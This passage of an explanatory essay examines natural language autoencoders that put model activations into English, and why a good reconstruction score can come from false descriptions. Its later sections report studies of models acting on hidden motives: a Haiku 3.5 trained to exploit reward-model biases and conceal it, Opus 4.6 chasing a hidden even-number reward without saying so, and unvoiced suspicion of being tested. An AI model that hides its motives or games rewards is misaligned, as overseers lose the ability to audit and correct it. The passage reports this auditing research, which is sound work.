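Here h̄ is the average activation. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between activations and h̄, and 0.15 between reconstructions and the original activations, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A reconstructor that always output h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Training on the summaries alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

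### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

FVE compares only two lists of numbers, h and its reconstruction, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of a description is true. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, explains that researchers count a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, because they can't check the description's accuracy directly. Any text that lets the reconstructor recover h therefore scores well, whether or not it is true.

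If the verbaliser wrote "ant" for every spider and "spider" for every ant, and the reconstructor had learned to swap them back, the reconstructions could be perfect even though every sentence about either animal would be false. Something similar happened in early experiments that skipped the summaries, where some runs ended in garbled text while the FVE went up.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the finished systems for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had a different model reword the descriptions from one of the released open systems. This did only 2.1% as much damage as substituting another activation's description. These tests make a code based on particular words or their order unlikely. They would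 not detect the swapped animals, since a reconstructor that had learned to swap the two concepts could also swap them in French. However, starting from accurate summaries makes such a swap improbable.

A description can single out an activation while being wrong about it, even without a private code. Chalnev, who independently developed much the same method, gives examples in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. In one, the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the verbaliser described Sarah giving away marbles. The details are wrong, but the description still distinguishes the activation from nearly all others, because few texts are about a girl giving away things that someone is counting.

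Chalnev measured this by generating a description of each of 1,000 activations, turning the description back into an activation, and finding the original activation nearest to it. This was the one described 95.7% of the time. But when a separate language model used the descriptions to answer simple questions about the texts, it did worse than linear probes on the same activations. The table shows the results for the activation at the last token of each text.

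| Property | Linear probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person described | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The comparison slightly disadvantages the verbaliser, which had to mention the right property without being given the question. It was also trained only on English text, and a version trained on several languages scored 78.5% on the last task. The verbaliser's arithmetic results are harder to explain this way. Given the activation after a problem with a two-digit answer, it never produced the answer and mostly named numbers like 5, 10, 12 or 15, whatever the problem was. A linear probe identified the answer's first digit every time.

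Denamganaï tested whether a description that identifies an activation also describes it correctly. The reconstructor turned each of two descriptions into a vector, and the description whose vector was closer to the real activation won. The activation's own description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of activations from other conversations. Against a copy of itself with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it won only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

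Denamganaï explains that training never requires a description to rule anything out. Two descriptions that differ in one claim are almost the same text, so the reconstructor turns them into almost the same vector. Denamganaï proposes adding a term to the training objective that rewards the system for distinguishing true descriptions from closely matched false ones.

The 60.2% comes from only 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 points, so the true figure could be 50% or more than 70%. The test also assumes that the verbaliser's original description is true. Where a detail was already false, changing it replaced one falsehood with another, so there was no reason to expect a better reconstruction from the original. Some of the changed details may not have been in the activation. The result therefore supports the explanation but measures the problem only roughly.

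Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, extend the argument to claims about what an activation does. They imagine a description saying that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the state. If so, one could delete the claim about softening bad news, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The score would change only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction, regardless of which claim is true.

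One result seems to count against them. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated false ones, which suggests that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the topic. All these claims were also about the text, not about what the model was doing with it. More tellingly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training while the FVE rose. If better reconstruction required truer descriptions, the rate should have fallen.

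But Šekrst and Geld go too far when they conclude that the score is completely insensitive to claims about what a state does. They concede elsewhere that changing such a claim can move the reconstruction a long way. The score is insensitive to whether the claim is true, and that is enough for their argument.

### What the descriptions have found

In practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as hypotheses and don't rely on the score. They trust general themes over details and give more weight to claims that recur at several positions in a text. Using the descriptions this way has revealed things nobody was looking for.

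An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, descriptions of its activations kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began, as if the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language.

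Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test a description by intervention. In one experiment, they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but hidden instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, reconstructed activations from the old and new versions, and added the difference to the model's real activation. This made odd answers much more common, while adding a random vector had less effect.

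This is better evidence than any reconstruction score, because it shows that the model's behaviour changes as the edited sentence predicts. A system that swapped the meanings of "reward" and "penalty" would probably have failed the test. The edit also didn't work just by making the model more likely to repeat the new word, since "penalty" is not a number. The setting is fragile, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through the public version of the model. Šekrst and Geld add that the edited state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a disposition to give certain answers, and all three would respond to the edit the same way.

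The most ambitious test used a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its developers had trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models share odd biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. The developers then trained Haiku to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Automated auditors with a verbaliser could discover the motive without access to the training data, and some of the verbaliser's descriptions named the Oxford study.

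However, this verbaliser started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so its weights contained what that model had learned from the invented documents. It might have decoded from an activation only that the model was adding chocolate to a recipe, and then produced the study from its own weights. The difference hardly matters to an auditor, because either route reveals something the suspect model has learned, but only decoding the study from the activation would show that the activation represented it.

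### Does English supply the missing rule?

A probe outputs a number, and its trainer decides what to call the property behind it, whereas a verbaliser outputs a sentence that already has a meaning in English. The conventions of English determine what that sentence means, but not how the verbaliser gets from the activation to the sentence.

How the verbaliser describes an activation depends on its training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude for initial summaries focused on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each snippet, and they acknowledge that these summaries introduced unknown biases. Suppose three teams started from different summaries of the same snippets, one about the topic of the text, another about the writer's intentions and the third about the model's thoughts. All three verbalisers could identify activations equally well and reach the same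 FVE, but their sentences could differ on whether an activation concerned a subject, a writer or the model itself. The score would give no reason to prefer one verbaliser over the others, just as accuracy gave no reason to prefer "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing" in the frog example.

The sentences can also be more specific than the evidence for them. In 10 of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, descriptions of its activations suggested in more than 5% of transcripts that the model thought someone was testing it. In seven of those ten, it never said so in its answers. When the researchers made the prompts more realistic, such descriptions generally became rarer or stayed about as common. This is good evidence that something in the activations distinguishes tests from ordinary use. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial wording or a familiar exam format would behave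 the same way. The results therefore fit both "the model believes this is a test" and "this prompt looks artificial". To separate the two, researchers could use real requests that look artificial and tests that look natural, though like the pellets for the frog, these would show only what the state responds to.

Unlike a linear probe, which applies a fixed rule, a verbaliser generates its words partly at random, so it describes the same activation differently each time. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalisers into question-answering oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by about ten percentage points.

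Like a probe, a verbaliser is a receiver that researchers have added, and the model under study never reads its descriptions. English gives researchers a far richer set of labels than any probe has, but they still have to check each claim in a description against how the network uses the activation.
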